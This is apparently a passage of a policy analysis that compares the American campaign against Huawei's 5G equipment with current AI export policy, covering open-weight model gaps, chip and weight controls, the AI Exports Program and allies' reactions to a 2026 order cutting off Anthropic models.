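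Open-weight developers can create a shorter delay themselves. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards and gave selected security partners early access. That is enough time to repair a few urgent flaws, but repairing thousands would take far longer.

Delay is less useful against dangers that nobody can patch. A few months would not give a country time to develop and stockpile vaccines against a new biological weapon. If closed models become able to help create such weapons, an open equivalent might follow within a year. That possibility is a reason to prepare early, and it makes the decision whether to publish such weights as important as protecting the closed ones.

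### Whether the gap will widen

American companies' advantage in computing capacity could grow. Bogaart and colleagues report that the capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, so a country that receives only a tenth of it falls further behind in absolute terms. Closed developers may also gain from their users' feedback, which is hard to collect from people who run a downloaded copy on their own machines. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that closed developers will train models directly on this feedback.

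The measurements do not yet show a clear trend. Epoch's average gap was three months from 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026. AISI found that the cyber gap shrank from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. When it published this result, AISI warned that open models might not repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump, but GLM-5.3 came close within five months.

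Controls on chips and remote access could widen the gap by slowing a rival's work on a substitute. Protecting weights cannot widen it, because it only stops a thief from getting a model sooner than it could build one. The value of that protection therefore depends on how long building a substitute would take. The Huawei controls lasted longer because they denied the company the means of making chips as well as the finished chip. For AI, this makes chip controls and limits on distillation the more powerful tools for slowing a rival, while weight security keeps one theft from cancelling their effect.

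## Winning other countries' cooperation

The chip controls on Huawei worked partly because a Taiwanese manufacturer had to obey American law. The United States had no such power over the foreign operators that bought Huawei's base stations, so it had to persuade their governments. Many governments signed declarations, but far fewer passed bans. With AI, the United States also wants other countries to buy American technology and accept American conditions on its use. The June 2026 order to Anthropic made this harder to achieve.

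### The Prague Proposals and the Clean Network

In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries, the EU and NATO met in Prague to discuss 5G security. The Czech chairman then published *The Prague Proposals* (2019), which Carrier Management (2019) described as non-binding and naming no supplier. He advised governments to consider whether another state could influence a supplier, looking at how that state is governed and whether it has agreements on security, cybercrime or data protection. He also wanted state finance for 5G to be open and commercially reasonable, a standard that would be hard for Chinese export credit to meet.

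The White House endorsed the proposals. They left every country free to set its own security rules, so a government could endorse them and still buy from Huawei. That freedom probably made the proposals easy to support.

The Clean Network of August 2020 was more ambitious. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo expanded an earlier scheme to keep distrusted equipment out of the 5G connections of American diplomatic buildings. As Fidler explains, the new programme also covered telecom carriers, app stores, apps, cloud computing and undersea cables. Governments and companies joined by making a political declaration, according to PISM's *The Clean Network Initiative as an Element of the U.S.-China Competition*. By late November, Pompeo claimed that 53 countries and territories and 180 telecom companies had joined.

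These numbers overstate what members had agreed to do. In the U.S. Department of State's *The Transatlantic Alliance Goes Clean* (2020), Pompeo said that adopting the EU's voluntary 5G toolbox was enough to qualify, but most EU members were slow to turn the toolbox into law. Brazil also declared its support but did not bar Huawei from commercial networks when it auctioned 5G frequencies in 2021. The Krach Institute for Tech Diplomacy, which the programme's architects run, reports that the Spanish operator Telefónica promised its German network would soon contain no equipment from untrusted vendors. However, most German mobile sites still use Huawei 5G radios.

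American officials also made threats. In March 2019 Richard Grenell, the ambassador in Berlin, warned the German government that the United States might share less intelligence if Germany let Huawei into its 5G networks. In February 2020 he extended the warning to all countries. Germany allowed its operators to keep Huawei's radios, and Britain announced its 35% cap despite similar warnings. There is no public sign that Washington carried out the threat. Doing so would also have meant losing intelligence from its allies. Britain changed its policy only after American chip rules altered what Huawei could build.

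Some governments did not share the American fear of spying. Mahathir Mohamad, then Malaysia's prime minister, said in May 2019 that his country would use Huawei's technology as much as possible, and asked what there was to spy on in Malaysia.

### Huawei's sales since the campaign

The research company Dell'Oro put Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market at about 28% in 2019. It was 31% in the first half of 2025, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*. Huawei's protected position at home explains part of this, but it also led outside China, with 21% to Nokia's 17% and Ericsson's 16%. IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* reports that Huawei gained more market share outside China in early 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points.

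Those figures include equipment such as optical links and routers. For radio access networks, where the 5G dispute was fiercest, the research company Omdia ranks suppliers by region in TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn*:

| Region, 2025 | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
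| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

The campaign may have limited Huawei's growth, especially in Europe, but Huawei still led in the regions where buyers had the least money and the least reason to side with Washington.

### Few suppliers and cheap credit

A government that excludes Huawei has few other suppliers to choose from. Five companies held 96% of the radio access market in the first half of 2026, according to Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell’Oro Group*. Two of them, Huawei and ZTE, are Chinese, which leaves Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung. The market also lost about a fifth of its value between 2022 and 2024 (IEEE ComSoc, 2026), so new companies had little reason to enter.

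Open RAN was supposed to change this by setting public standards for the links between a base station's parts, so that an operator could buy radios from one company, baseband hardware from another and software from a third. A small manufacturer could then compete for one part without building a whole network. The Czech chairman of the Prague 5G Security Conference expected this to lower barriers to entry and strengthen the supply chain (*Prague Proposals on Telecommunications Supplier Diversity*, 2021).

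Operators are adopting the Open RAN standards but mostly not mixing suppliers. In 2023 the American operator AT&T announced an Open RAN programme built around a contract with Ericsson worth up to $14 billion. Buying from one large company is convenient because an operator with several suppliers has to find out which one is responsible when something fails. Dell'Oro's Stefan Pongratz, quoted in Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*, thinks Open RAN is likely to play a major role in later 5G and early 6G networks, but that multi-vendor networks are unlikely to do so. The five largest suppliers' combined share rose by about one percentage point in 2025.

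Chinese suppliers also had an advantage in finance because state banks lent to their customers. Sharma cites a Samsung executive who told British lawmakers that no profit-seeking company could match the resulting prices. In an example with invented interest rates, a government that borrows $1.5 billion and repays it in ten equal yearly instalments pays about $224 million a year at 8%, but $167 million at 2%. A competitor whose customer has to borrow at 8% must cut its price by about a quarter to offer the lower yearly payment.

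The United States at first offered little money for alternatives to Huawei. PISM reports that in November 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill offering $750 million for 5G networks inside the United States. China had lent Ethiopia twice that amount in 2006. A separate proposal to support networks in central and eastern Europe was still a draft.

### Ethiopia's bargain

Ethiopia's 2006 deal with ZTE shows what a poor country could gain from Chinese credit. Sharma writes that no Western lender would offer the same terms, and the Chinese loan did not require Ethiopia to liberalise its economy. The government kept control of its telecom sector, and mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years.

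Ethiopia had awarded enormous contracts without competition and later faced more than a decade of repayments. Giving Huawei part of the later work protected Ethiopia against high prices from either supplier, but not against pressure from Beijing, since both were Chinese.

Ethiopia's choice was reasonable given the offers it had. An American warning about espionage would not have helped it build a network. A competing offer with similar credit might have changed the decision, and even if Ethiopia had still chosen ZTE, it could have negotiated better terms.

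### Where the comparison holds for AI

Sharma argues that American politicians are wrong to apply the Huawei comparison to model weights. She thinks it holds instead for the chips, cloud services, training courses and finance that a country needs to use the weights.

Her evidence is that Chinese companies offer these things together, often in the countries where they built telecom networks. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt along with an Arabic language model, and has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to attract customers to its paid cloud. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their chips the day it was released in spring 2026. CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) describes "AI in a box" packages, in which Alibaba and Huawei claim to combine chips,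 cloud services and trained models for buyers with less technical experience.

This shows what the companies are trying to sell, but not that customers will become dependent. American companies run similar training programmes, and Sharma acknowledges that African AI projects already rely heavily on American clouds and grants. A customer can also use a Chinese model without buying the rest of the package. The comparison is strongest for a government that buys the chips and the data centre on credit, because it owes money on equipment that works best with one country's products.

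In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister presented a national AI system that would run DeepSeek's model on Huawei chips. The US Commerce Department had warned the previous week that using Huawei's AI chips could break American export rules. Malaysia's government withdrew the announcement within a day, amid American pressure.

The episode supports Sharma's distinction. American pressure worked against the chips, which Malaysia would have had to import and install, but it could not prevent anyone there from downloading DeepSeek's weights. The episode also complicates her argument about dependence, because Malaysia easily gave up the Chinese package, which had barely begun. The episode does not show whether Malaysia could have done so after five years of building on Huawei chips, which is the more important question. As for sovereignty, Malaysia had described open Chinese models as something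 it could control, and then changed its plans because a foreign government objected.

### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump created the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025 to compete with such packages. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* invited groups of companies to design packages for sale abroad that had to include hardware, data, models, security and applications. The agency received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026).

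The Commerce Department, which by then called AI "Super Intelligence", approved the first 33 groups in November 2026. American diplomats will offer the groups' packages to foreign buyers from a "menu", according to Stan (2026) in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*. Approved groups get diplomatic help, faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. These benefits reduce obstacles for sellers but guarantee neither loans nor sales, and after more than a year the programme's main result is a list of approved sellers.

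*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) had argued in June that the government left strategic decisions to industry without telling companies which markets mattered or what foreign buyers wanted. The first project was in South Korea, a rich American ally where China was not about to win the market. The paper proposed that officials write down a foreign partner's needs, invite American companies to compete, and let the partner choose. Competition would also reassure the partner that it would not be tied to one vendor.

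In a second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, companies can seek support for a single deal without offering a complete package. But the American company still has to apply, so a country without an interested supplier has no obvious way to start.

The larger commitments have come through direct agreements between governments. *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes one in which the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips by the end of 2028, with up to 200,000 for American companies operating in Qatar and up to 100,000 for Qatar's national AI company. In return, Qatar accepted rules on physical access, remote access and customer checks, which the Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor. But Qatar can pay for its own data centres, so the deal shows little about how the United States would compete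 for a country like Ethiopia.

The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance on chip supply and AI infrastructure whose members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and India. In August 2026 the State Department started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

### How allies took the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

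The June 2026 export order gave these partners a reason to doubt American supply. The EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO were among the organisations that lost access without notice, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British prime minister's office asked for an exemption, and the White House replied that there was "zero chance". The European Commission also opened talks with the White House, since Anthropic could not restore access itself. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty, and that measures should not discriminate against partners.

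The French AI and Digital Council wrote more bluntly in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order, that the "kill switch" was no longer a hypothesis. It called for more European computing power, efforts to attract engineers from abroad, and European research on frontier models. French politicians from the far left to the far right drew similar conclusions.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis disagrees with the "kill switch" description. He thinks American officials probably wanted the models offline for everyone because of a security problem. They reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily. No American law gave officials a clear and immediate way to stop domestic use of a model. Export law was available, but it distinguishes Americans from foreigners, so the order did too. In his view, Europe was affected because the legal tool was blunt,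 not because officials singled it out.

Christakis still criticises officials for consulting no allies and reportedly giving Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. The order also restricted access by nationality instead of by threat, so it barred a French hospital's security team from using the models but not an American criminal.

His account of the original motive is plausible, but it explains the following two weeks less well. The government refused to exempt Britain, and when it first relaxed the order, it restored Mythos 5 to selected American companies and agencies (Zimmermann, 2026, *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block*). For four days, some American defenders had the model while their allied counterparts did not. This does not prove hostility towards Europe, but the motive matters less to a foreign customer than the result, because a hospital loses its software whatever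 the motive was.

### Changes beyond statements

There is much less evidence of changed spending than of alarm. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) lists several European moves away from American technology, but they came before the shutdown. The European Parliament had replaced Google's search engine with Qwant, a French one, and Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft.

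The Commission's technology package, including its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, also came before the order. It aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years, but the Commission had not confirmed the source of the money when Nolan wrote. The French developer Mistral was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion from investors, a large sum for a European AI company, while Meta alone planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026).

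Customers' choice of models may have changed more. According to Sharma, Moonshot's revenue from paid access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3 in July. Some customers may have wanted a supplier outside American control, but Kimi K3 was also much better than its predecessor, so it is unclear from this figure how much the shutdown contributed.

AI Frontiers had expected the immediate harm to be modest. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available, open models were only months behind, and European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their services. The controls also ended after 18 days, before most organisations could have completed a purchase. A similar order in five years could do far more damage if ministries and hospitals rely on these models by then.

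### Terms that partners might accept

The 5G campaign worked best where governments already worried about China and operators could afford Ericsson or Nokia. For AI, Sharma recommends that the United States offer good open models together with affordable computing power and finance. This would address buyers' fear of being cut off, which a closed American model cannot do. But the United States would give up control over those models, so the approach suits models for ordinary government and business use better than models with the most dangerous abilities.

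For closed models, officials could give allied governments confidential notice, which would help win their cooperation without alerting attackers. Officials could also let vetted defenders abroad keep their access, as they later did for American defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute would have been an obvious organisation to consult, because it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

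Partners are also more likely to accept duties if they get something definite in return. Qatar accepted security checks in return for a specific number of chips and a specific delivery period. Malaysia, by contrast, began requiring permits for exports of American AI chips in July 2025, and in November 2026 the United States put it on a list of five countries that need licences to receive such chips. In *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and worse treatment under export rules. Smuggling through Malaysia may justify the licences, but a partner that tightens its own rules and then faces new restrictions has less reason to tighten them again.

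Giving allies a say in the rules could reduce their suspicion of American motives. Just Security notes that allies came to question whether the Biden administration's unilateral chip controls were meant for security or for commercial competition with China. Sharing evidence is one way to address such doubts, and the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 show that this is practical. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan can also insist on a say because they make equipment and components that American AI companies need.

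How many partners the United States needs depends on what it wants them to do. A few governments that accept inspections of their data centres would help protect closed weights more than 53 that have only signed a declaration, because a single theft is enough to lose control of the weights. Restricting chip sales requires wider agreement, since smugglers can move to whichever country has the weakest checks.
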